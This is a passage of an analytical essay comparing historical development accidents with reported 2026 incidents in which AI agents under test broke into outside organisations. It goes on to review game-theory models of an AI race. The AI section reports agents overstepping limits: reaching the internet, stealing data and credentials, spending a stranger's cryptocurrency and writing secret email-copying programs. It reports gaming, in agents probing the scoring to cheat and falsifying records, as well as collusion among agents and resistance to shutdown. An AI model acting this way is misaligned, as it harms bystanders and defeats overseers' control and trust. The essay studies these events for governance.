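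A technician may have let the 1977 H1N1 flu strain escape from a laboratory, or it may have come from a trial of a live vaccine that had not been weakened enough. In April 1976, experts meeting at the World Health Organization (WHO) had urged extreme caution over live vaccines that some researchers were planning to make from another H1N1 strain, according to *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment*. Rozo and Gronvall (2015), in *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate*, also considered a deliberate release. They found a natural origin unlikely but thought nobody could settle the matter without new evidence. Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, treat the case as a confirmed accidental release, but the evidence does not confirm this. The virus's genes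 show that people had probably stored it, but not who released it or how.

Chinese and Soviet virologists denied an escape. According to Dhawan and colleagues, Western scientists avoided the subject because they wanted to keep working with their counterparts across the Cold War divide. Nobody was held responsible for the outbreak, and no government based a treaty on it, although estimates of the death toll vary widely and are far higher than for Sverdlovsk.

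Dhawan and colleagues found reports of 70 laboratory escapes between 1901 and 2024. Of these, 56 caused illness in the community and 29 caused deaths. In one probable escape, in Venezuela and Colombia in 1995, a mosquito-borne virus infected at least 100,000 people and killed about 300. The virus was identical to one that nearby laboratories used to make diagnostic materials, so the escape may have had nothing to do with weapons.

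### Rules for civilian laboratories

The convention leaves research of this kind to national governments. Since 2007 the WHO's International Health Regulations have required countries to report any outbreak that could become an international emergency, whatever its origin, within 24 hours of assessing it. This duty is broader than the one the superpowers accepted for nuclear accidents in 1971, but it applies only after people have begun to fall ill.

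Some governments have also tried to restrict the experiments themselves. Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new ability or strengthens one it has. Most of it is harmless. The dispute is about experiments that could make a dangerous germ deadlier or easier to catch. *Zika Virus Focuses the Gain-of-Function Debate* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2016) traces the dispute to two papers published in 2012, for which researchers had passed H5N1 bird flu through ferrets until it could spread between the animals by air. H5N1 had killed more than 60 per cent of the people known to have caught it but rarely spread from person to person. The researchers wanted to know which mutations health services should watch for. Critics replied that the experiments had created the danger they were meant to warn about.

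In early 2012, influenza researchers from several countries agreed among themselves to stop such work for 60 days. The pause lasted more than eight months, according to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*. Few laboratories did this work, so they could agree on a pause without a treaty.

After its own laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu, the American government in October 2014 stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. It ended the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a review of each proposal. Opponents of the research often cited the 1977 influenza as a warning. Rozo and Gronvall thought it was a poor example, because failing to weaken a vaccine virus enough would be a different kind of mistake from an experiment that strengthens a virus.

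A stricter American policy followed on 20 July 2026, stating that some research "should not be undertaken domestically or abroad in any circumstance" (United States Government, 2026). Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research* (2026) explains that the policy can apply to any biological agent, whereas earlier rules relied mainly on lists of germs. It covers work that aims at certain results, or has a substantial risk of producing them, and could seriously harm society. These results include making a germ spread more easily and helping it evade vaccines. Borderline projects can still get money after reviews by the institution, the funding agency and an independent body. Scientists who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

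According to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), the policy was due to take effect in mid-November, and some specialists feared that it would leave the country less prepared for the next outbreak. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reported that even some scientists who wanted tighter rules thought the wording too vague. The wording is vague partly because the policy dropped the lists of germs. A laboratory can tell from a list exactly whether the rules cover its work, but a list can't include a germ that nobody has thought of yet.

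The policy works mainly through federal funding. It can apply to foreign laboratories that take American grants, and institutions that receive federal money must also oversee some research funded by others. It does not bind companies that take no federal money or laboratories supported by another government.

### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists asked their colleagues not to build mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist. Many molecules of life come in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. Natural proteins use left-handed building blocks, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be made of molecules with the opposite handedness.

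Living things recognise each other by shape, so immune systems might fail to notice a mirror bacterium, and the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. It would find less food, since many nutrients would have the wrong form for it. But the group thought a robust one could survive outside the laboratory and infect people, animals and plants. Several of them had previously hoped to create such organisms, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. They published their case in *Science*, with a 299-page technical report, when the technology was, by their estimate, at least a decade away. By contrast, the physicists who asked in 1942 whether a bomb could ignite the air had kept the question secret.

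Many biologists agree with them. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass as saying that "pretty much everyone" does. The objections are mostly about how certain the danger is and how much research to stop. British government science advisers pointed out that a mirror structure might make it harder for a bacterium to infect ordinary cells, according to the Russian-language news site KZ24. Nobody can test this without building a mirror bacterium. Mirror molecules could also make good drugs, because the body breaks them down slowly, and chemists who work on them don't want to lose that research.

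Hardly anyone proposes banning mirror molecules. The difficult cases fall between those molecules and a complete mirror cell. For example, a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, would be very useful for making drugs but would also remove one of the largest obstacles to making a mirror cell.

No treaty deals specifically with mirror bacteria. Wain-Hobson (2026) reports in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that a footnote to the American policy of July 2026 puts them under its funding ban. The Biological Weapons Convention would forbid states from developing them as weapons, but a biologist who built one out of curiosity could claim a peaceful purpose. The campaign's biggest advantage is that mirror bacteria have almost no military appeal, since no army could aim them or protect its own country from them.

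### Tests that destroy satellites

On 11 January 2007 China fired a missile at one of its old weather satellites, Fengyun-1C, about 850 kilometres up. The collision produced roughly 3,500 fragments large enough to track, more than any other single event in orbit, and many more too small to track. The air at that height is too thin to slow them much, so some will stay in orbit for decades. China took twelve days to confirm the test, but the United States had already tracked the debris.

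Russia destroyed its satellite Cosmos 1408 in a test on 15 November 2021, at a height of about 480 kilometres. The United States reported more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris, and the count later rose to about 1,800. The seven people on the International Space Station, two of them Russian, took shelter in their spacecraft. Russia's defence minister said the debris was no threat. Most of it fell back into the atmosphere within about two years because the test took place at a much lower altitude than China's.

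China and Russia must have expected their satellite-destroying tests to create some debris, but the tests count as development accidents for the same reason as Castle Bravo. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 already required a state to consult other states before an experiment that might seriously interfere with their activities in space, and neither China nor Russia did so.

In April 2022 the United States promised not to destroy satellites in tests of missiles launched from the Earth. It gave up little, because it had already destroyed satellites this way in 1985 and 2008 and could keep testing its missiles by aiming at an empty point in space or at another missile. It also had more satellites to lose than anyone else. The promise does not cover possessing such missiles, using them in war, or attacking satellites by other means, such as lasers or other satellites.

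On 7 December 2022, the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, for a non-binding resolution calling on all countries to make the same commitment. By late 2023, 37 countries had done so, including Britain, Japan and every member of the European Union. The other three countries that have destroyed satellites with missiles, China, India and Russia, had not. India had abstained from the vote, while China and Russia had voted against the resolution. They objected that the United States had waited until its own tests were finished, and that the resolution did not restrict the weapons themselves. They wanted a treaty against placing weapons in space, which the United States considered impossible to verify. Their complaint about the timing is fair, but the debris is still just as dangerous to their own spacecraft.

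### Comparing the cases

| | Nuclear tests in the air | Biological escapes | Satellite-destroying tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can see | The explosion and its fallout | Often only an outbreak of uncertain origin | The fragments, usually within hours |
| How the harm spreads | With the wind, then it fades | With the wind, or from person to person without a clear limit | Around the Earth, for years or decades |
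| Military value | High, but underground tests kept most of it | Low in American eyes in 1972, high in Soviet practice | Modest, since a missile can be tested without a collision |
| Limits | A treaty that needed no inspectors | A ban on development without inspectors, and national rules on research | National pledges and a non-binding resolution |

The harm from a biological escape can spread furthest, yet limits on biological work are the hardest to check. Satellite-destroying tests are easy to detect, but China and Russia still did not join the pledge against them. Having a less harmful way to test seems to have mattered at least as much as ease of detection. In 1963 the superpowers could move their nuclear tests underground, and in 2022 the United States could stop destroying satellites in tests and keep its missiles. A germ-weapons programme had no similar way to continue within the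 rules, and the Soviet Union continued its programme in secret.

These few cases cannot show that any of these features caused the result. Several of the features changed together, and each agreement had other causes, such as the Cuban missile crisis for the Partial Test Ban Treaty. China has made no pledge but has not destroyed another satellite since 2007, perhaps because of foreign anger or because its engineers learned what they needed from that test. The cases are also not a random sample, because nobody can study an accident that a government has kept hidden, and biological accidents are probably the easiest to hide.

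## Is frontier AI a technology of this kind?

Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, caused several accidents during development in 2026. Systems that companies were testing broke into the computers of outside organisations. The accidents harmed only a few organisations, and people were able to stop them. But some victims noticed nothing, and one that did could not tell whose system had attacked it. AI accidents can therefore be hard to detect and trace, which makes them more like laboratory escapes than nuclear tests.

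### The attack on Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers, announced that an AI system had broken into part of its network. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the AI reached some internal datasets and several credentials (passwords and digital keys that open other systems). The company detected the break-in itself, with the help of AI monitoring. Its staff shut the AI out and found no sign that it had altered the models or data the public uses. They did not know who had built the AI system.

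OpenAI had been testing how well its models could attack software. It ran them as agents, programs that carry out a long task by themselves, with reduced safeguards so that it could measure their full capabilities. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got onto the internet without permission and attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, running commands on dozens of its servers and obtaining some private data. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of this. In a statement of 21 July, later updated, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had also used accounts on four other services.

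OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' records. Their report, published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The report found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scoring worked, whereas OpenAI had said in July that they were after the test's answers. Some agents carried on even after noting in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task.

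The researchers had only six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at a single week. They relied heavily on AI agents, which they described as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long records. OpenAI could also remove confidential details, though the researchers said they had disclosed any other removals that mattered to their conclusions.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving each other messages and using the internet without permission. In early July, the agents overloaded an internal server and it failed. The security team repaired the server without realising what the agents had been doing, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. A security alert led to a full investigation on 19 July. The programmer Simon Willison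 writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard that it already had.

### Accidents at other companies

OpenAI's announcement led a competitor, Anthropic, to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, had left the connection open.

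In the worst case, a model obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model put harmful software online, and it ran on 15 outside computers, including one belonging to a security company. Anthropic said that the cause was closer to an operational failure than to a model pursuing its own aims. The oldest model continued its attack after recognising that the target was real, while the newest stopped, but Anthropic acknowledged that three cases were too few to show that newer models behave better.

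Irregular also ran the tests in which models from Meta and Google broke into other companies. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reports that Meta's model changed the internal systems of the company it entered. Meta blamed a configuration error, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Willison (2026) quotes a press report describing three break-ins by Google's Gemini. A contractor that works for several developers can repeat the same mistake with each of them.

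| Developer | When it happened | Harm to outsiders | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11–13 July | Hugging Face lost some private data and credentials; agents used accounts on four other services | Hugging Face detected it and announced it on 16 July; OpenAI admitted its part on 21 July |
| Anthropic | From April | Break-ins at three organisations | Anthropic found them on 24 July, began telling the victims on 27 July and published on 30 July |
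| Google | May | Break-ins at three companies | Google confirmed them after the other three developers had disclosed theirs |
| Meta | By early August | A break-in at one company, with changes to its systems | Meta confirmed it on 5 August |

British researchers later counted 19 unauthorised actions by OpenAI and Anthropic agents in tests that involved real outside systems (Abdullahi, 2026, *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*). In October, OpenAI published four more incidents from June, three of which it had discovered only in August or September (Financiarul, Romania, *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*). One agent spent money from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet. Another downloaded 147,451 rows of an organisation's private data and kept its access even after someone had undone its changes. A third took 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website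 that had at first rejected its request.

### Spread, stopping and visibility

An AI system can attack any computer it can reach over the internet, so distance doesn't protect anyone. But the harm that developers reported in 2026 was small compared with fallout or an epidemic. It consisted mostly of stolen data and credentials, and the cost to victims of repairs and investigations.

It could have spread further if the agents had copied themselves to other computers, as Danzig had feared AI might. Anthropic reported that none of its models had done this. In the Hugging Face attack, the number of agents taking part grew quickly as they found one another's messages, but OpenAI had started all of them. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison quotes, warned that this limit may not last. He wrote that if millions of people have personal agents that read email and shared documents, the agents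 will provide "exactly the ingredients that a worm needs". A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next.

AI accidents are easier to stop than fallout or an outbreak, because AI runs on computers that their owners can turn off. OpenAI ended the test runs and locked away the research model. Hugging Face had contained the attack before OpenAI knew about it. But a shutdown works only if someone notices the problem in time and finds every part of it. OpenAI finished rebuilding its damaged server on 8 July, and agents were misusing it again the same day. A developer also cannot recall a model after publishing its files for download.

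Experts use "loss of control" for somewhat different events. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. A United Nations scientific panel on AI used the term for a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. The Hugging Face attack fits that definition if failing to notice a problem counts as being unable to stop it, since OpenAI's agents acted outside their limits for weeks. Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it could end the tests. The cases therefore show that containment failed and that bystanders were harmed, but they do not show an AI system that its developers could not shut down, and they give little idea of how likely such a system is.

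In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot and said it might be the last. That was a personal view, and whether it proves right depends on how fast later systems improve. The test conditions also matter, because Anthropic ran its test models without the safeguards on its public models, which it said would have blocked what the test models did. It left them off to measure what the models could do, much as the scientists at Castle Bravo put their bomb on a reef to suit their instruments.

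AI compares worst with nuclear tests on how visible its accidents are. In the Anthropic case, the two victims that the company could reach had not noticed the break-ins, and Hugging Face could not identify its attacker. Even the developer's own records may be inaccurate. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the records it evaluated, because they wrongly expected the scoring system to read them. A foreign government would know even less than the developer. All four developers in the table are American, but this may only reflect which companies disclose their accidents.

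### Limits of the nuclear comparison

The strongest similarity between frontier AI and nuclear weapons is that both need scarce physical inputs. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and a frontier model needs large numbers of advanced chips. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, accept this but think the differences matter more. A power station can run without enriching uranium to bomb grade, so inspectors can look for activities that have no peaceful purpose. Peaceful and dangerous uses of AI can't be separated this way, because a system that helps chemists find a drug might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

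AI is also more widely held. Klyman and Piliero point out that companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023, while governments built two. Anyone can copy a published model, and removing its built-in restrictions is cheap. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) argues that AI laboratories can now alter global security faster than governments can design rules.

Despite these problems, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) keep the comparison in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* because nuclear arms control is the longest record of hostile great powers building ways to check on each other. They admit that those checks relied on physical measurements, such as detecting neutrons from a warhead, and that nobody has an equivalent test for whether an AI model will do harm. AI also changes so quickly that systems may be out of date by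 the time negotiators finish an agreement about them. They suspect it may be too early for formal limits and prefer measures that make military AI programmes more open to each other.

These differences matter less for preventing accidents than for controlling weapons. The 1963 treaty banned every nuclear explosion in the air, so no one had to distinguish civilian explosions from military ones. Governments could likewise restrict dangerous AI tests without deciding whether the model was a weapon. The wide spread of AI is also less of an obstacle than it seems, because few companies can afford to train the most capable models. Detection is a harder problem, because an AI test produces no signal that other countries can pick up.

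Klyman and Piliero would rather regulate behaviour than try to contain the technology. They suggest that countries tell each other about dangerous incidents and the start of large training runs. They would also make each country responsible for what its companies do, as the Outer Space Treaty does for private spacecraft. The warning channel that the United States and China announced in September might eventually carry such notices.

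### Pauses, promises and a voluntary accord

Anthropic stopped all its tests of hacking ability on 23 July, the day it first saw signs that its models had reached the internet. It also paused some training, according to the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an automated summary of news reports. OpenAI delayed some of its largest training runs and said it would slow the growth of its models' abilities when its safeguards needed time to catch up.

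OpenAI soon had to stop again. In September it paused the training of its most capable models after an agent in training got past its internet restrictions, according to the Associated Press and the Press Trust of India. It then shelved a model it had planned to release in October. These pauses were more than gestures, because the companies lost time and perhaps money. But each company decided for itself when to stop and restart, and a competitor could use a pause to catch up.

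Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took up that problem on 12 September in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to letting in outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that his company would do the same. Outside evaluation was the easiest of Amodei's proposals to accept, because a company can let in evaluators without waiting for its rivals or slowing down.

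President Trump rejected new restrictions within days. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes him as saying, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" On 29 September he and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by company boards. It has no legal force. The Associated Press reported that Trump also vowed never to "stifle" AI. Good auditors might have noticed OpenAI's warning signs in May, but the accord lets the companies decide how fast to develop AI.

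On 18 November OpenAI disclosed another accident. An agent had written programs to secretly copy outgoing email to someone who was not authorised to see it, but it never ran them. Hindustan Times reported that this happened a few weeks before the disclosure, a much shorter delay than for the June incidents.

### Proposals for an international halt

Calls to stop had begun before these accidents. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be built safely and strong public support for building it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose work led to modern AI, signed the statement, as did the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao.

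The statement is only a few lines long and does not specify who would decide that scientists agreed, or at what stage the ban would stop a company's work. The systems that broke into other organisations in 2026 were well short of superintelligence, so a company could have obeyed the ban and still had the same accidents.

A much more detailed proposal came in November 2025 from the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition to ban training runs above a fixed amount of computation and monitor smaller ones. The treaty would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made the treaty easier to evade. People could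 keep using existing AI systems.

The MIRI draft sets its limit earlier in development than the ABM Treaty, which did not restrict laboratory work. The difference matters because some of OpenAI's agents first reached the internet while they were still in training. The draft would have prevented the training of new models as large as those that caused the 2026 accidents, though companies could still have tested existing ones. It would also have prevented much harmless work. Scher and colleagues accepted that governments were not yet willing to sign anything like it.

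Rendall and colleagues argue for restraint but do not draft a treaty. They see two familiar dangers in an AI race, that the United States might lose it and that it might start a war. The third danger is that people might lose control of AI, in which case it would not matter which country had been ahead. They want the United States to improve safety alone and with others, and they maintain that China does not yet seem intent on racing to superintelligence. Outsiders cannot easily confirm this, and it could change if Chinese leaders came to believe the United States was about to win.

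### Would limits hand the lead to China?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue against any agreement in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by an American institute that favours a strong nuclear deterrent. They expect China to cheat. They argue that courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not have to. They cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union's poor record on arms control. They also think China wants limits because it is behind, so anything that slows everyone down helps it catch up.

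They think verification would fail because the same model can write a legal brief or a fraudulent email without any change that an inspector could count. They want the United States to deny China advanced chips and the machines that make them, and to develop AI as fast as possible.

The Soviet record is more mixed than they suggest. The Soviet Union secretly broke the ban on biological weapons, where nobody could inspect compliance, but it stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, where the United States could have detected a violation. This record supports their fear of cheating mainly for agreements that are hard to verify, and an AI agreement might well be one. Their point about the American lead also depends on cheating, because if both countries actually stopped, the United States would stay ahead, although China could use the time to build up its chip industry.

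Dodge and Hochberg's alternative, denying chips to China, has a similar weakness. They admit that smugglers and foreign cloud services already get around American chip controls, and that enforcement would have to be much stricter. A government that could track chips well enough to keep them from China would have gone some way towards being able to verify a treaty. Denying chips to a rival would also do nothing to prevent accidents at American companies. Dodge and Hochberg published their article on 13 July, while OpenAI's agents were still inside Hugging Face's systems and before anyone had announced the intrusion. They did cite experiments in which AI models resisted being shut down as a reason to control the spread of the technology.

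Official Chinese documents support part of what each side claims. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which China's government published in October 2023, says that AI should always remain under human control. It also objects to countries using technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" to hold back others, which plainly refers to American chip controls. In July 2025, China released an action plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. That September, Chinese regulators issued a safety framework that lists preventing loss of control among its principles.

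These documents call for testing, shared standards and wider access to the technology, especially for developing countries. None of them proposes to stop training more capable models. Dodge and Hochberg see the proposed organisation as a way for China to write the rules and obtain foreign technology. China may well hope for that, but a government can want a rival's technology and also fear an accident with it. The documents suggest that China would ask for relief from the chip controls in return for accepting limits, and those controls are what Dodge and Hochberg least want the United States to give up.

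## Does a shared danger make rivals hold back?

Dodge and Hochberg stress the danger of falling behind in AI, while Rendall and colleagues stress the danger of losing control of it. Game theorists have tried to settle this kind of dispute by writing down what each country would gain and lose. David Tan finds that the prospect of a disaster affecting everyone does nothing to slow a race, however large the disaster would be. Several others find that a large enough danger makes it stable for both countries to hold back. Their results differ mainly because they make different assumptions about how much danger a country removes by stopping.

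### Four payoffs

Suppose two countries each choose whether to race or to pause. Each country then has four possible payoffs:

- C, if both pause
- T, if it races while the other pauses
- R, if both race
- S, if it pauses while the other races

A country compares C with T if it expects its rival to pause, and R with S if it expects its rival to race.

In a prisoner's dilemma, T is larger than C, C is larger than R, and R is larger than S. In an assurance game, C is larger than T, but R is still larger than S. Game theorists call an outcome stable if neither country could do better by changing only its own choice. A pause by both countries is stable if C is larger than T.

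### Why a disaster can cancel out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, imagines two countries near the end of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do all the mental work people do. Each country chooses when to deploy its system, and the first to deploy gets nearly all the benefit. But if the AI is unsafe, both countries suffer the same disaster. The longer they spend on safety research before deployment, the less likely this is.

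If the follower gets nothing from a safe AI, the two payoffs are:

leader = (chance of safe AI × value of the AI) − (chance of disaster × cost of disaster) − cost of deploying

follower = − (chance of disaster × cost of disaster)

A country wants to lead if its payoff from leading is larger than its payoff from not leading. The disaster lowers both payoffs by the same amount, so it does not affect the choice. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect". He argues that a country cannot avoid the catastrophe by holding back, as it could in a nuclear standoff.

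For example, suppose the AI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, deploying it costs 1 unit and a disaster would do each country 10 units of damage. Each country wants to deploy first as soon as the AI is worth more than 1.25, but the first to deploy gains on average only if the AI is worth more than 3.75. Between these two values, a country deploys an AI that it expects to make it worse off, because otherwise its rival will deploy one. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If a disaster would do 100 units of damage instead of 10, the lower limit stays at 1.25 while the upper limit rises to 26.25, so a greater danger widens the suicide region.

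The race gets worse if each country thinks it is more careful than its rival. Each then has an extra reason to deploy first, to prevent a disaster caused by the other, and this reason grows with the size of the disaster. In the example, a country that gave its own AI an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's a 70 per cent chance would deploy as soon as its own AI had any value. Tan quotes heads of AI companies who have justified their work in much this way. By the same formula, a country that trusted its rival's safety work more than its own would have a reason to wait, but few governments are likely to trust a rival that much.

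The danger cancels out in Tan's argument because he compares deploying now with letting the rival deploy now, at the same level of safety. If the rival needs another year, waiting gives both countries another year of safety research, and by Tan's formula the danger falls. He accepts that a leader who is sure the rival is far behind can wait. His result therefore applies to the last stage of a close race. He also never compares leading with an outcome in which neither country deploys.

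### Changing the payoffs

Tan expects voluntary pauses to fail because they leave the payoffs as they are. He proposes two ways to change them.

One option is liability, under which the leader would have to put up a large deposit in advance and would lose it by deploying an AI without an independent safety certificate. Only the leader would face this cost, so it would not cancel out. Tan calculates that the deposit should be twice what the disaster would cost one country, because two countries would suffer. In the example, the deposit would be 20, and the leader would wait until the AI was worth 6.25, the point at which the two countries together would break even.

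Tan admits that nobody could put up a deposit of twice the cost of a global catastrophe. He thinks a smaller deposit would still delay deployment, and that the rule would be most useful for disasters that people survive. His formula also does not quite match his proposal. Under the proposal, the leader loses the deposit for skipping the certificate, but in the formula it loses the deposit only if the AI turns out to be unsafe. The proposal would work as calculated only if the inspectors who issue certificates could tell safe AI from unsafe AI.

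The other remedy is a "windfall clause", under which developers would promise in advance to share exceptional gains from AI. In the example, guaranteeing the follower 40 per cent of the benefits would delay deployment as much as the deposit of 20. If the two shared the benefits equally, neither would gain anything by going first. Tan wants to use both remedies, since liability makes unsafe deployment more expensive and sharing reduces developers' fear of coming second.

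Fines and prize-sharing both need someone to enforce them. No regulator can fine the United States or China as it could a company. Sharing the prize depends on the winner keeping its promise at the point when, on Tan's assumptions, it dominates the loser in every field. The promise would be more believable if the loser could still put pressure on the winner, but then the race would not be winner-takes-all.

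### When restraint becomes stable

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model a choice made before the race begins. Two countries simultaneously choose between a normal pace of development and a faster one that neglects safety. One or the other is certain to build AGI. The key assumption is that if either country accelerates, both suffer the full harm of a disaster.

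When its rival keeps to the normal pace, a country gains this much by accelerating, before counting the disaster:

(0.5 − x) × (A − B)

Suppose coming first is worth 10 units to a country, coming second is worth 2, and the slower country has a 25% chance of coming first. A country then gains 2 units by accelerating. If the disaster would do each country less than 2 units of harm, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it would do more, it is stable for both to keep to the normal pace.

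But it is also stable for both countries to accelerate. Once its rival has accelerated, a country suffers the same loss from the disaster whatever it does, and it still gains 2 by accelerating too. This is the same cancellation Tan describes, although Abraham and colleagues do not use the term. A large disaster removes a country's reason to accelerate first, but the country still has reason to follow a rival that accelerates.

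In a model of a longer race, AGI may or may not arrive in each period, and ordinary AI brings in some income meanwhile. Each country can then threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does so once. The threat works best if AGI is probably far off and both countries earn more by developing AI steadily than by racing. Each country must also be able to see when the other accelerates.

Tan replies that this describes a choice made before a race, whereas in his model the race is already under way. This difference explains much of the disagreement, but rivals can sometimes stop mid-race, as they did during the nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961.

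Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence imply that racing is extremely dangerous. These assumptions are that the first country with superintelligence would have a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about survival. A rival that saw itself losing might attack data centres before the system was ready. An AI that could defeat a great power's armed forces would be a mortal threat to its own makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could use the AI to overthrow their own government.

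They therefore describe the choice between racing and cooperating as a "trust dilemma", another name for an assurance game. In their illustration, C is 10, T is 2, R is 1 and S is 0. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than one in nine. This requires very little trust, but only because they set the value of mutual restraint (C) so high.

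Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a country would choose to race. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control, but that if it holds back there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, an outcome it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about survival would go ahead. They answer that the two countries could avoid this by checking on each other, even if the checks were imperfect. Their argument therefore shows that an agreement could hold once reached, but not that the countries would reach one.

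*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, gives a rule for when a pause by both sides becomes stable. If a disaster would be as bad as winning would be good, its probability has to exceed 50 per cent. The threshold falls to 10 per cent if the disaster would be nine times as bad, and to 1 per cent if it would be 99 times as bad. The rule leaves out how bad it would be to lose the race, because a country whose rival has paused cannot lose. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper, similarly finds that including cumulative risks in a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

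### Four outcomes for unequal rivals

Most of these models treat the two countries as equals, but *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) has a frontrunner and a laggard. Each chooses between racing to superintelligence and a moratorium. A country that races and wins runs a 15 per cent risk of disaster, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. A country that pauses and still comes first runs no such risk, so the danger depends entirely on whether the winner raced. Two of the writers work for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence.

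They find four possible outcomes, depending on how bad a disaster would be and how far ahead the frontrunner is:

- In Safe Harmony, both countries pause because neither thinks the extra chance of winning is worth the danger.
- In Preemption, both race because they fear coming second more than they fear a disaster. This is most likely when the two are nearly level.
- In Trust, each pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if it expects the other to race.
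- In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses because it is likely to win anyway, and the laggard races to overtake it.

The formulas in the paper's appendix show how bad a disaster has to be for each outcome. If two equal countries are in a race where the winner gets everything and a small lead matters a good deal, one that races while the other pauses raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent. In this case, both race if a disaster would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, the outcome depends on trust. Above that, each country does better to pause even if the other races.

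Suppose the frontrunner has a 90 per cent chance of winning when both pause. The laggard can raise its own chance from 10 to 33 per cent by racing alone. If a disaster would be between about 1 and 3.7 times as bad as a safe win would be good, the laggard races and the frontrunner does not. Both countries face the same danger, but only the one that already expects to win holds back. A large lead can therefore make a pause harder to agree on, even if it makes the leader more willing.

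Roussel and colleagues find that pausing becomes more attractive if the winner gains less over the loser, or if technological uncertainty is greater. They describe this as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all, but one country always wins in their formulas, so the uncertainty is really about how far luck can outweigh a lead. They also assume that a pause makes superintelligence completely safe. If some danger remained after any realistic pause, the case for pausing would be weaker.

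### One example, different answers

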